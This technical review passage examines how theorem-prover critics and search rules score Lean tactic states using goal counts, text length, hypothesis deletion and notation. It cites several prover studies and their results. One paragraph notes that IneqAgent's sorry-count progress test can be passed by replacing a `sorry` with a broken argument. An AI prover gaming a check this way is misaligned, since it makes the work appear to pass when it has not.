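Because the term applies only to successful proofs, a prover can't get it by opening and closing goals in a loop without finishing. But it also gives no guidance about failures, since an attempt that closes nine of ten goals receives the same reward as one that closes none. The experiment therefore tested whether the goal count is a good way to choose among finished proofs, not whether it shows how near an unfinished proof is to completion.

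Even among finished proofs, a weight of 1.0 may have been too high. The training algorithm compares each attempt with the average reward for its theorem. Suppose 18 of 24 attempts succeed, each success earns 1 and each failure earns 0, and 17 of the successes also receive a goal-count bonus of 1. The average reward is then about 1.46. The one successful proof without a bonus earns only 1, which is below average, so training makes it less likely. Ji and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

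The result for the tactic count is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes the reward as favouring proofs with fewer tactics, but the printed formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs. Unless we know which version was run, we can't tell what the improvement to 69.2% is evidence for.

All of this evidence comes from a prover trained with a hand-written goal count, so it doesn't show how a learned critic treats the number of goals. It also doesn't show that rewarding individual steps is a bad idea. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a method that rewards tactics based on Lean's verdict on them and where the first error occurs. The method consistently did better than training on final outcomes alone, both on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems. Its reward uses information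 about whether a step is valid, which the goal count doesn't contain.

*IneqAgent* uses a related count, the number of `sorry` markers, in its search. One of its tests for progress checks whether this number has fallen, and a new version of the proof can pass even if Lean rejects it. The prover can therefore pass this test by replacing a `sorry` with a broken argument, although the language model that scores the same step is instructed not to reward removing a `sorry` without a valid proof.

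### When the count is a fair guide

The number of open goals tracks progress well when the goals are independent and about equally hard. Suppose a proof checks a claim about whole numbers separately for each possible remainder on division by 10, and one routine calculation tactic closes each case. If the prover handles the cases one at a time, the number of open goals equals the number of tactics left, so a critic could measure the remaining work by counting goals.

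Treating many open goals as a sign of difficulty is also somewhat reasonable. *Nazrin* suggests that the largest number of goals open at once is one measure of how hard a proof is. But this measure describes the whole proof, and a hard proof can be almost finished.

A fall in the number of open goals is usually better evidence about progress than a rise. When a prover closes an independent goal and opens no others, the remaining work falls by whatever that goal required, so the proof has advanced. A rise is ambiguous because it might come from a useful decomposition, a pointless case split or a transitivity step whose middle value is still unknown.

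The number of open goals is more useful for following one proof attempt than for choosing between attempts. Within a single attempt, after the last split, each drop in the count means that a goal has been closed. But a search mostly has to compare states produced by different tactics, which may have divided the problem differently. One branch may have a single goal that contains nearly all of the original difficulty, while another has four goals that a standard tactic can close. Ranking by goal count would put the first branch ahead, even though the second is easier to finish.

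## Does a shorter state mean a nearer proof?

The length of the printed state is a weak guide to how much of a proof remains. A finished proof has no goals left to print, and many useful tactics shorten the text. But the length also depends on how Lean prints each expression and on which abbreviations the prover has introduced, and some abbreviations shorten a goal while making it false.

### Where the characters come from

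A tactic state is longer when its statements are complicated, and also when it has more goals, because each goal comes with its own copy of the hypotheses. When `constructor` splits the goal x * y ≤ 1 / 4 ∧ 0 < x * y, the state grows from 67 characters to 125, although the proof is one tactic closer to the end. A critic that scores shorter states higher will therefore tend to give lower scores to states with more goals, even if it never counts the goals.

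The length of a printed state also depends on the printer's settings, and Lean's source code lists dozens of them. If `pp.notation` is off, the statement x * y ≤ 1 / 4 prints as `LE.le (HMul.hMul x y) (HDiv.hDiv 1 4)`, which is almost three times as long. The option `pp.all` turns off notation and also prints the inferred type information, or *implicit arguments*, such as which kind of number a multiplication applies to. Neither setting changes the distance to a proof, but a critic trained on the default printout and then given the explicit one might wrongly score every proof as further from completion.

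Conversions between kinds of number also add characters. When a proof uses a natural number n as a real number, Lean inserts a *coercion*, an automatic conversion, and prints the result as ↑n. The tactic `push_cast` moves coercions inward, for example from ↑(a + b) to ↑a + ↑b. This shortens a sum of two terms by one character, leaves a sum of three the same length, and lengthens a sum of four or more. The tactic does the same job in each case, so the change in length doesn't indicate whether it was useful.

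Short text can also leave out something the critic needs. By default, the goal 1 / 4 = 0 looks the same for natural numbers, where it is true because Lean's division rounds down, and for real numbers, where it is false. A critic that reads only the printed text has to give both states the same score. Turning on `pp.numericTypes` fixes this by printing the type of each number, but makes the text longer. No setting seems to solve the problem completely. Pu (2025), in *pretty printing that preserves types*, asked Lean users whether printed text could always be read back as the original expression, and they answered that this was hard to achieve.

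The printed text can depend on which tactic came last. In *TryThis uses the '⋯' token from elided proofs*, a discussion started by Goens (2024), a user reported that Lean's editor display hid the value of a local definition after the tactic `use` and showed it again one line later, although the definition had not changed. Kyle Miller, who implemented the setting responsible, explained that `use` creates the wrong kind of placeholder for the remaining goal. Whether a critic receives the shortened version depends on how the surrounding software extracts the state.

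### Two ways to write s for x * y

A prover can shorten the goal in the running example by writing s for the product x * y. The tactic `set s := x * y with hs` does this and leaves the following state:

```
x y : ℝ
hx : 0 < x
hy : 0 < y
h : x + y = 1
s : ℝ := x * y
hs : s = x * y
⊢ s ≤ 1 / 4
```

According to Mathlib's documentation, `set` replaces the expression wherever it can and adds the equation as a hypothesis. The edit is reversible, because rewriting with `hs` turns s back into x * y. The original proof still works in three tactics if the second one becomes `rw [hs, hy']`, which restores the product before it replaces y.

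The tactic `generalize x * y = s` produces exactly the same goal, but a different set of hypotheses:

```
x y : ℝ
hx : 0 < x
hy : 0 < y
h : x + y = 1
s : ℝ
⊢ s ≤ 1 / 4
```

Now s is an arbitrary real number, unrelated to x and y. The hypotheses allow x = y = 1/2 and s = 1, so the goal is false and no sequence of tactics can prove it. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's textbook, warns about this with a smaller example, in which replacing 3 with x turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 2 + x = 5, which is unprovable for an arbitrary x. Adding a label, as in `generalize hs : x * y = s`, keeps the equation as a hypothesis, so the goal can still be proved.

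| Tactic in the opening state | Goal afterwards | Characters in the whole state | Tactics left in the same proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | x * y ≤ 1 / 4 | 55 | 3 |
| `set s := x * y with hs` | s ≤ 1 / 4 | 79 | 3 |
| `generalize hs : x * y = s` | s ≤ 1 / 4 | 70 | 3 |
| `generalize x * y = s` | s ≤ 1 / 4 | 56 | No proof exists |

All three abbreviations shorten the goal by four characters, so a critic that relied mainly on the goal would score them alike. One that relied on the length of the whole state would do worse, by ranking the only unprovable result above the other two.

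This preference extends beyond the example. Suppose an expression has L characters and occurs k times. Replacing it with s saves k(L − 1) characters. Plain `generalize` then adds 5 characters for the line that introduces s, while `set` with a label adds 18 + 2L because it writes the expression out twice more. For x * y, where L is 5, plain `generalize` shortens the state if the product occurs at least twice, but `set` shortens it only if the product occurs at least eight times. Keeping the link between s and the expression takes more characters when the expression is longer.

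In the version of the theorem that also claims 0 < x * y, the product does occur twice, and `generalize` cuts the state from 67 characters to 64, but the shorter state is false.

Dropping the link is sometimes harmless. The textbook also replaces 3 by x in the goal 3 = 3, which leaves x = x, and that is true for any x. The link matters if the proof requires some fact about the abbreviated expression, and the length of the text doesn't show whether it does. Successful proofs contain unlabelled uses of `generalize` only where dropping the link did no harm, so training only on these proofs gives a critic little basis for scoring such uses lower.

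A safe abbreviation can also become unsafe later. Without the label, `set s := x * y` leaves a state of 65 characters, in which only the definition `s : ℝ := x * y` links `s` to the product. Some of Lean's automation can use that definition. The tactic `grind`, for instance, replaces local definitions with their values by default, according to Lean's reference. But the tactic `clear_value s` removes the value, which leaves the same 56-character state as plain `generalize` and makes the goal unprovable. The tactic does have legitimate uses. When Kudryashov (2021), in *set tactic*, asked other Lean users how to make such a definition opaque, one of them suggested `clear_value`.

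### When longer text is closer to a proof

The state in the running example gets longer before the last tactic closes the goal, but definitions give a simpler case. Suppose a file contains

```
def Small (x y : ℝ) : Prop := x * y ≤ 1 / 4
```

and the goal is `Small x y`. This goal hides the inequality behind a name, and `nlinarith` doesn't normally look inside such definitions. The tactic `unfold Small` replaces the name with its meaning. The state grows from 51 characters to 55, and the number of tactics left falls from four to three.

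The prover can also shorten the state while making the proof longer. Lean's tactic reference describes `change`, which replaces a goal with another statement that is equal to it by definition. From the original state, `change Small x y` shortens the text by four characters but adds a step to the proof. `unfold` reverses the edit, so nothing is lost, but a critic that scored shorter states higher would count the `change` as progress and the `unfold` as a setback.

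Length can also rise while the distance d stays the same and the prover's chance of success p improves. Just before the last tactic of the running example, the prover could record the decisive fact as a hypothesis:

```
hsq : 0 ≤ (2 * x - 1) ^ 2
```

The state then has 101 characters instead of 76. One tactic can still finish the proof, so d remains 1, but the prover can now call `nlinarith` without having to find the right square.

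Favoring long text would be no better, because unfolding can expose details that the proof doesn't need. For example, the reference describes a low-level tactic, `delta`, that reveals how Lean compiled a recursive definition. It is more useful to check whether the new text contains something the next tactic can use.

### A search that prefers short states

In *MPS-Prover*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) built a preference for short states into a proof search by hand. Their prover, a 7-billion-parameter language model, proposes one tactic at a time, and a learned critic predicts each state's distance from a finished proof. They worried about relying on the critic alone, so they added three simple rules.

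The search keeps up to four states at a time. The prover suggests eight tactics for each, which gives up to 32 candidates for the next round. The critic chooses the candidate with the smallest predicted distance, and each rule chooses one as well:

- The tactic rule prefers tactics with high scores on a hand-written scale from 0 to 6. Tactics that restructure a proof, such as `induction` and `rcases`, score 6, along with some that can close a goal. Rewriting scores 5, general simplification 3 and basic numerical simplification 1. A tactic that isn't on the list scores 3.
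- The fewest-cases rule prefers the state in which the word "case" occurs least often.
- The shortest-state rule prefers the state with the shortest text.

If two of them choose the same state, the search keeps one copy.

If the shortest-state rule picks a bad state, it wastes one of the four places. It can't lower the score of the state the critic ranks highest, as it could if the rules were added to the critic's score in a weighted sum.

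Counting the word "case" gives only a rough count of the goals, because Lean prints it above named goals and omits it above unnamed ones. In the conjunction example, the opening state has no "case" label, splitting the goal adds two, and proving one half leaves one. The fewest-cases rule therefore ranks the state with one half left to prove below the untouched theorem. The rules also conflict, because the tactic rule gives its top score to `rcases` and `induction`, which often create the extra cases that the fewest-cases rule ranks lower.

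Liang and colleagues describe three ways in which step-by-step provers fail. First, the critic's preference for certain tactics leads the search to repeat similar steps. They attribute this to tactics such as `have` and the general-purpose simplifiers, which are common in the training data because they apply broadly and seldom cause errors. Second, a badly chosen tactic oversimplifies the conditions and leaves an unprovable state, as unlabelled `generalize` does in the running example. Third, a powerful tactic runs without making progress.

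Only the first of these is directly about bias in the critic, although Liang and colleagues also show a search in which the critic's scores led to an unprovable state. They give examples of the failures but do not report how often each occurs. One of their comparisons is consistent with the claim about repetition. On problems that both methods solved, a search guided by the critic alone found longer proofs, with a smaller share of distinct tactics. Part of that difference may come from the tactic rule, which is designed to favour some kinds of tactic. None of these results shows that the critic gave higher scores to shorter text.

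To measure what each part contributed, Liang and colleagues replaced one selection rule at a time with a random choice. They ran each version on the 244 problems of miniF2F, with a budget equal to 64 passes of the full search:

| Version | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 177 |
| Without filtering the training data | 176 |
| Random choice instead of the tactic rule | 174 |
| Random choice instead of the fewest-cases rule | 173 |
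| Random choice instead of the shortest-state rule | 172 |
| Random choice instead of the critic | 164 |

The filtering in the second row removed tactics that left the state unchanged and theorems with proofs of three steps or fewer, which made up about 40% of the data. It would have removed the running example because its proof is too short.

The shortest-state rule was the most useful of the three, but only by a problem or two. Without it, the system solved five fewer problems, about 2% of the benchmark. Liang and colleagues give one result for each version and don't say which problems each one solved, so it is hard to tell how much of this difference is luck. If removing the rule lost five problems and gained none, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. If it lost ten and gained five, the figure would be about 30%. The critic's contribution is much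 harder to attribute to chance. Even if removing the critic lost 20 problems and gained 7, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

At smaller budgets, the full method proved 171 problems in 16 passes and 165 in a single pass. Removing the shortest-state rule therefore reduced the number of problems proved about as much as cutting the budget by three quarters. Without the critic, the method proved one problem fewer in 64 passes than the full method did in one.

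So short states probably carry a little useful information for search. The ablation compares the shortest state only with a random one, which is easy to beat, and not with the critic's second choice, which could have filled the same place. It also doesn't show why short states helped. They may have been closer to a proof, or they may have offset a bias in the critic, as Liang and colleagues believe. They may also have been quicker to process, which would matter because each search was limited to one hour.

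Using a shortest-state rule to guard against oversimplified states is somewhat contradictory, since oversimplified states are often short. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that every rule has its own bias, and rely on a variety of rules to keep good states in the search.

Suppose the prover suggests four tactics in the opening state of the running example: the useful one, which adds y = 1 − x, the two abbreviations `set ... with hs` and unlabelled `generalize`, and a case split with `rcases`. The shortest-state rule chooses `generalize`, which leaves a state of 56 characters, compared with 70 after the useful tactic. The tactic rule chooses the case split, which scores 6 while the others score 3. The fewest-cases rule rejects the case split but ties the other three. The search therefore keeps the useful tactic only if the critic chooses it or the tie happens to break in its favour. If the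 critic had also learned to prefer short text, it would choose the false goal produced by `generalize` too. The search would keep a single copy of that goal, and would keep the useful tactic only if it won the tie.

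## Does removing hypotheses help, or only tidy the state?

Deleting a hypothesis always makes the state shorter, but it rarely brings the proof closer and can make the goal unprovable. It can still help a particular prover, because irrelevant facts slow down automatic tactics and may distract language models.

### What `clear` does

The tactic `clear` deletes hypotheses by name. It fails if anything left in the state still refers to them, according to its description on LeanSearch, a search engine for Lean's libraries. In the running example, `clear x` fails because the goal mentions x. Lean's programming interface also has a version that leaves the state unchanged in such cases. These checks keep the remaining statements meaningful, but they don't test whether the goal still follows from the remaining hypotheses.

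Deleting a hypothesis can't make an unprovable goal provable. Suppose `clear` turns a state s into s′. Any proof that starts from s′ also gives a proof from s, which runs `clear` first and then continues in the same way. In terms of distance,

d(s) ≤ 1 + d(s′).

So one use of `clear` reduces the distance to a finished proof by at most one tactic, however many hypotheses it deletes. It can increase that distance without limit, because d(s′) can be infinite.

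Removing hypotheses usually doesn't help, because tactics that work in the smaller state tend to work in the larger one too. Induction is an exception. Suppose the goal is 0 + n = n and the state also contains the unneeded fact `hn : 0 < n`. Induction on n should let the prover assume the claim for n while proving it for n + 1. But Lean includes `hn` in the induction, so the assumption becomes 0 < n → 0 + n = n, which can't be used when n is 0. Clearing `hn` first avoids the problem.

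### Two deletions that look alike

In the running example, `clear hx hy` leaves a true goal:

```
x y : ℝ
h : x + y = 1
⊢ x * y ≤ 1 / 4
```

The original three-tactic proof still works. By contrast, `clear h` leaves a false one:

```
x y : ℝ
hx : 0 < x
hy : 0 < y
⊢ x * y ≤ 1 / 4
```

As before, x = y = 1 is a counterexample. Both states have the same goal as before, fewer hypotheses and less text, so a critic that rewards tidiness will raise its score for both. It will score the true state higher, but only because that edit deleted two facts instead of one. If the prover deletes only `hx`, the resulting state has as many hypotheses as the false state, which lacks `h`, but the false state is three characters shorter.

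Whether a fact is needed depends on the goal. In the version of the theorem that also claims 0 < x * y, splitting the conjunction leaves one goal that needs `h` but not `hx` or `hy`, and another that needs `hx` and `hy` but not `h`. It also depends on how far the proof has advanced. Once the prover has replaced y by 1 − x, the goal x * (1 − x) ≤ 1 / 4 holds for every real x. The prover could then delete all four facts, which would cut the state from 76 characters to 28, and the last tactic would still work.

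Lean has a cleanup routine that keeps the variables in the goal, any fact that mentions a variable it keeps, and anything those facts depend on. In the running example, it removes nothing, even just before the last tactic, because `h` links x to y. It can also remove important facts. If the state contains 0 < z and z < 0 for some z that the goal doesn't mention, the two facts contradict each other, so they prove any goal, but the routine removes both.

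Needed assumptions also get lost in practice. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) tested a prover on goals from the correctness proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, in the proof assistant Isabelle. Some goals appeared unprovable, typically because the software that extracted them from the original proofs had dropped an essential assumption.

### Why a smaller state can be easier for a prover

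Lean users sometimes clear hypotheses on purpose. In *clean-upon-use*, Breitner (2022) proposed a shorter way to delete a hypothesis after its last use, arguing that deleting it makes the goal easier to read and might speed up automatic tactics.

Removing hypotheses can reduce the work done by `nlinarith`, which multiplies known facts in pairs to find a useful combination. With m facts there are m(m + 1)/2 products, counting each fact times itself. Before the last tactic of the running example, the four facts in the state, the negated goal and the square supplied as a hint make six facts and so 21 products. Deleting the four facts in the state leaves three products. In a large state, such a reduction could determine whether the tactic finishes before its time limit.

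Deleting an unneeded fact can also make a prover fail. Suppose a prover habitually lists every positivity fact as a hint and calls `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (2 * x - 1), hx]`. After `clear hx`, Lean rejects the call because the name no longer exists, although the proof didn't need that fact. In the seL4 experiments, references to missing facts made up nearly two thirds of the errors on theorems the prover failed to prove.

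### How provers respond to extra facts

Most of the recent evidence is about *premises*, the theorems a prover receives from a library, rather than hypotheses in a tactic state. In *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) built a tool that selects premises and passes them to automatic provers. They found that including the needed theorems mattered much more than excluding useless ones, and that the best number of premises to supply was at least 16. They still excluded 479 basic logic theorems that were often technically relevant but never useful to the automation.

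Well-chosen premises can also help language-model provers. In *DAPS*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave selected premises to Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a model that writes whole Lean proofs. The premises raised its success rate on miniF2F from 49.90% to 54.03% with four attempts per problem, a gain of about ten problems out of 244.

Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *TheoremBench*, come closer to the question, because they put the extra facts into the theorem statement as hypotheses. For each classical theorem, they took earlier results that a known proof uses and added them as explicit assumptions. They then compared four provers, with 64 attempts per theorem:

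| Prover | Theorem alone | With earlier results as hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 3.5% | 3.5% |

All these rates are consistent with a set of 57 theorems. If that is the size, DeepSeek's prover went from 3 proofs to 15, and Kimina's gained only one. Goedel-Prover-SFT did not benefit from the same help. A critic that gave higher scores to states with fewer hypotheses would have lowered its score for the versions that DeepSeek's prover solved much more often.

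The surrounding source file has mixed effects on proof success. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) tested models with the proof assistant Rocq and found that most did worse without either the rest of the file or the definitions and theorems from other files, and worst without both. But in one of the two projects, the rest of the file helped less with longer proofs and sometimes reduced success. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that longer contexts were often associated with failed proofs in seven Lean projects. In the project with the longest contexts, most theorems with more than 40,000 characters of context remained unproved. This is only a correlation, and harder theorems tend to come later in large, complicated files.

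Clearer evidence of distraction comes from general-purpose language models working outside a proof assistant. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on logic problems that contained irrelevant statements. Removing those statements raised accuracy from 50.0% to 57.4% on the hard problems, but only from 94.2% to 94.4% on the easy ones. Putting the remaining premises in logical order then raised accuracy on the hard problems to 62.4%, without removing anything more. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) gave models one or two commonly used theorems as hints on 40 inequality problems written in ordinary mathematical language, and found that the hints tended to make weaker models less accurate. In one example, o3-mini abandoned a sound approach to apply an irrelevant theorem it had been given.

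So irrelevant facts can hurt, but leaving out useful ones seems to hurt formal provers more. None of these experiments deleted hypotheses from a tactic state or measured a critic's score.

### An ordering that counts deletion as a setback

*Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Stern, Alhessi and colleagues, 2020) describes Proverbot9001, an older search system for Coq with a rule that is the opposite of a preference for tidy states. If two states have the same goal, it treats the one with fewer assumptions as at least as hard.

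The definition first compares single goals, each taken together with its hypotheses. One such pair, O₁, is at least as hard as another, O₂, if their goals are the same and every hypothesis in O₁ is also in O₂. A state σ₁ is at least as hard as σ₂ if, for every goal in σ₂, some goal in σ₁ is at least as hard. A state with added goals is therefore also at least as hard as the original.

After each tactic, Proverbot9001 compares the new state with the earlier states on the same path. If the new state is at least as hard as one of them, the search abandons that branch. In the running example, it would abandon the branch after `clear hx` and after `clear h`. The rule doesn't identify which deletion is harmless, but this rarely matters, because a proof that works without `hx` usually works with it. Rejecting `clear hx` therefore does little harm, while rejecting `clear h` keeps the search from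 trying to prove a false goal. The rule can still reject a useful deletion, such as the one before induction.

It doesn't catch every loss of information. It misses unlabelled `generalize` because that tactic changes the goal. The formal definition also treats a hypothesis's name as part of the hypothesis, so it would miss a single step that deletes `hx` and renames `h`.

*NanoProof* has a similar but narrower rule. It rejects a tactic if the resulting goal matches an earlier one on the path, ignoring names, order and spacing. In one run, this removed 18% of otherwise valid tactics. The rule would catch a renamed copy of the opening state but not the state after `clear hx`, because a missing hypothesis makes the two goals different.

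### Useless facts that look like results

A prover can also make a state look more advanced by adding facts. Successful proofs often collect intermediate results with `have`, so a critic trained on them may learn that a growing list of hypotheses is a good sign. But a prover can always add another true fact. In the running example, it could copy `h` under a new name, or record that 0 ≤ (x − 1)², then 0 ≤ (x − 2)², and so on. These edits lose no information, because `clear` can undo them, and the original proof still has three tactics left.

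Useful and useless additions can look almost identical. Just before the last tactic, compare these two facts:

```
hsq : 0 ≤ (2 * x - 1) ^ 2
hsq : 0 ≤ (2 * x - 3) ^ 2
```

Both facts are true, and each adds 25 characters to the state. The one containing 1 is the decisive square from the original proof, but the one containing 3 doesn't help. A critic that relied on length, hypothesis count or notation would score the two states alike.

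Proverbot9001's ordering doesn't stop the prover from adding useless hypotheses, because a state with a new hypothesis never counts as at least as hard as the old state on that goal. NanoProof's check doesn't stop this either, because each new fact makes the goal different from all earlier ones.

Provers sometimes clutter the state with redundant hypotheses. In *FormalMATH*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) examined 100 failed proofs from each of five provers. A language model classified the errors, and human experts corrected its labels. They found redundant hypotheses in 18% to 36% of the proofs, depending on the prover. In their example, the prover removes three items from the state and immediately puts them back unchanged. Yu and colleagues note that such steps aren't logical errors. They looked only at failed proofs, so the figures don't show that clutter caused the failures.

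One remedy is to remove useless steps before training. *NanoProof* does this by deleting a tactic and checking whether the rest of the proof still works. In one run, it shortened 59% of the proofs with more than one tactic, and one example went from 30 tactics to 3. This keeps a useless `have` from entering the training data as a step towards a proof. But the shortened proofs contain few useless facts, so a critic trained on them may not learn to ignore such facts.

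### Which way should the score move?

Suppose a higher score means that a proof is closer. A sound critic should then respond to these edits as follows:

| Edit | Tactics left in the same proof | Critic that estimates d | Critic that estimates p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete `h` from the opening state | 3 → no proof exists | Lowest possible score | Lowest possible score |
| Delete `hx` from the opening state | 3 → 3 | No change | Small rise or fall, depending on the prover |
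| Delete a fact that obstructs the next tactic | Falls by at most 1, the cost of `clear` | Rise by at most one step | Rise |
| Add y = 1 − x | 3 → 2 | Rise | Rise, if the prover can use it |
| Add 0 ≤ (2x − 3)² | 3 → 3 | No change | No change or a small fall |

The inequality for `clear` limits how much the predictions of a critic that estimates the number of remaining steps, such as LeanProgress, can fall after a deletion. If the prediction falls from 8 to 4 after a single `clear`, at least one of those numbers must be wrong as an estimate of d. A critic that estimates p has no such limit, because a deletion might let a tactic finish that would otherwise time out. But it should still give the state without `h` a probability of zero, since no prover can prove a false goal.

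## Does familiar notation earn a better score than it should?

Language-model provers often prove a theorem more easily in one notation than in another. A critic trained on their proofs could learn to score the easier notation higher, but experiments so far have tested provers and other models, not critics. Whether the higher score would be a mistake depends on what the critic is supposed to predict.

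### The same theorem in different notation

Lean's tactics ignore many differences in notation. In the running example, the three-tactic proof survives all of these edits:

| Edit to the opening state | New text | Change needed in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Rename x and y to a and b | `a * b ≤ 1 / 4` | The same renaming |
| Rename `h` | `sum_eq_one : x + y = 1` | None |
| Swap the factors | `y * x ≤ 1 / 4` | None |
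| Turn the inequality around | `1 / 4 ≥ x * y` | None |
| Swap the sides of the equation | `h : 1 = x + y` | None |

The number of goals and hypotheses stays the same throughout, and only the longer hypothesis name changes the length of the text. If a critic scored the other four versions differently from the original, it would be responding to the notation.

Other proofs are more sensitive to order. In the version of the theorem that also includes 0 < x * y, `exact mul_pos hx hy` proves that part. If the goal is 0 < y * x instead, Lean rejects this tactic and accepts `exact mul_pos hy hx`. One tactic is still enough, but a prover that always cites the facts in the usual order will fail. Olejniczak and colleagues give a similar example of a proof that works for n + 1 but fails for 1 + n.

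Names occasionally affect the proof itself in Lean, too. Lean prints a dagger after a name that the prover can't use, for instance because a newer variable has the same name. To refer to the marked variable by name, the prover first has to rename it, which takes an extra tactic.

Some differences in a theorem's source text that affect a prover reading it don't affect a critic that reads tactic states. For example, writing `(x : ℝ) (y : ℝ)` instead of `(x y : ℝ)` changes the source but not the printed state. The order of factors and the choice of names also appear in the state, so they could still affect the critic's score.

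### Success rates on rewritten theorems

Olejniczak and colleagues use *success invariance* to mean that a prover's chance of proving a theorem doesn't depend on how the theorem is stated. Let s(T) be the probability that one attempt produces a valid proof of theorem T. Two theorems T and T′ are equivalent if some sequence of tactics leads from T to T′ and another leads back. A prover is success-invariant if s(T) = s(T′) for every equivalent pair.

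To test this, they built miniF2F-rw from the 488 problems in miniF2F. The language model GPT-5.4 wrote 5 to 15 rewrites of each problem. Some were simple, such as changing a < b to b > a, while others replaced a statement about divisibility with one about remainders. In a fifth of the rewrites, GPT-5.4 also renamed the variables and hypotheses. The researchers removed rewrites that made a problem trivial or needlessly complicated, and kept the rest only if Lean-checked proofs showed that the rewrite and the original implied each other. This left 5,726 of more than 7,500 statements.

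They gave each prover 64 attempts per statement and used the results to estimate its chance of success within eight attempts. The table compares the original problems with randomly chosen rewrites, averaged over 20,000 selections:

| Prover | Validation, original | Validation, rewritten | Test, original | Test, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
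| Goedel-Prover-DPO | 58.6% | 53.9% | 52.9% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% |

Each split has 244 problems. DeepSeek's prover lost the equivalent of about 18 problems on the validation split and 5 on the test split. The test result is less certain, because the choice of rewrites alone gave a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points.

Olejniczak and colleagues attribute the larger validation loss to surface structures that influenced the choice of model during development. If they are right, part of the original statements' advantage comes from familiarity with those particular problems, not from a general preference for standard notation.

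When DeepSeek wrote out its reasoning before the proof, its validation loss fell from 7.3 points to 2.2, but its test loss was 2.5 points, slightly more than without reasoning. Reasoning may therefore help most where the prover had overfitted to particular statements.

These averages don't isolate the effect of notation, because only a minority of the rewrites changed any names, and some changed the algebra. One replaced x² + 4x + 4 < 20 with (x + 2)² < 20, which completes the square for the prover. The averages also hide cases in which the rewritten statement was much easier for the prover than the original. DeepSeek's prover failed all 64 attempts at some original statements but solved a rewritten version in 8 of 16 attempts, or even all 16.

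### Restated problems and renamed variables

Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) made larger changes in *MathAdv*. Their benchmark contains 321 advanced problems, and for 30 of them experts wrote another version that looks different but relies on the same mathematical ideas. For example, one original describes a triangle as the set of all weighted averages of its corners, while the new version describes it as the smallest convex set containing them.

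Of the 14 systems compared, 11 solved more problems only in the original form than only in the restated form, and the other three solved equal numbers of each. The largest gap was 6 to 0, for Goedel-Prover-V2. DeepSeek-R1's was 4 to 0 and GPT-5.4's was 2 to 1. If neither form were easier, chance would produce a split as uneven as 6 to 0 about 3% of the time, which isn't very surprising for the largest of 14 gaps. The systems also attempted the same 30 problems, and several are versions of the same model, so their results are not independent.

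A restated problem may also need a longer proof. In the triangle example, the prover has to connect the smallest convex set with the weighted averages, which may take extra steps in Lean. A lower score for the restated version could then be accurate about the remaining proof as well as about the prover.

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) isolated the effect of variable names in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, but for language models solving problems in ordinary mathematical language. They renamed the variables in 1,051 Putnam competition problems. In a problem about a buoy, for example, the volume V became `volume`, the unrelated word `calendar`, the misleading `surfacearea` or the meaningless `mnbvcxza`. Across 18 models, descriptive names made almost no difference, and the other kinds lowered accuracy slightly. Accuracy fell much further when the problem's setting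 changed but the plan of the proof stayed the same.

An older experiment found a larger effect. In *Premise Selection for Theorem Proving by Deep Graph Embedding*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier, FormulaNet, to predict whether a known statement would be useful for proving a given theorem, which is a different task from a prover's or a progress critic's. Half the statements were useful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

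They compared two ways of representing a formula. A tree shows how its parts fit together, while a graph also shows which occurrences belong to the same variable. They trained versions with and without the original variable names, then shuffled the names in formulas that the classifiers had not seen:

| Input | Accuracy with original names | Accuracy with shuffled names |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with variable names | 89.7% | 82.3% |
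| Tree without variable names | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Graph with variable names | 89.8% | 83.5% |
| Graph without variable names | 89.9% | 89.9% |

Names helped the tree version, perhaps because they showed which occurrences were the same variable. The graph already contained that information, so names gave it no advantage on the original formulas. The graph version with names still came to depend on them, and lost more than six points when the names changed. A critic could likewise come to depend on names without becoming more accurate, and a test set with ordinary names would not reveal it.

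### What a critic would lose without names

Some names carry information that a critic needs. FormulaNet discards the names of variables but keeps those of constants, such as particular functions and numbers. A version given only the symbols in a formula, without their arrangement, was still right 81.5% of the time. *Passport* (2022) found that names also help provers in Coq. With information about identifiers added, three existing tools together proved 38% more theorems than before.

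Variable names can be informative too. Mathematicians often use n for a whole number and ε for a small positive real number, and a Lean user might use `hpos` for the fact that something is positive. These conventions are useful as long as people follow them, but Lean doesn't enforce them.

The neural networks in *GamePad* can't depend on variable names, because they represent each variable inside a formula by a random vector and draw a new one every time they process the formula. They still beat the simple classifier at predicting how much of a proof remained, so variable names aren't essential for this task. However, *GamePad* doesn't compare these networks with a version that includes names.

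*Names Don't Matter* (2026) describes a way to keep the names of interchangeable symbols from affecting how a Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes them. The network runs a parallel copy of the computation for each interchangeable symbol and averages information across the copies. The paper's central theorem is that renaming these symbols in the input renames them in the output and changes nothing else. If a critic had this design and its score were an ordinary number, renaming the symbols would leave the score unchanged.

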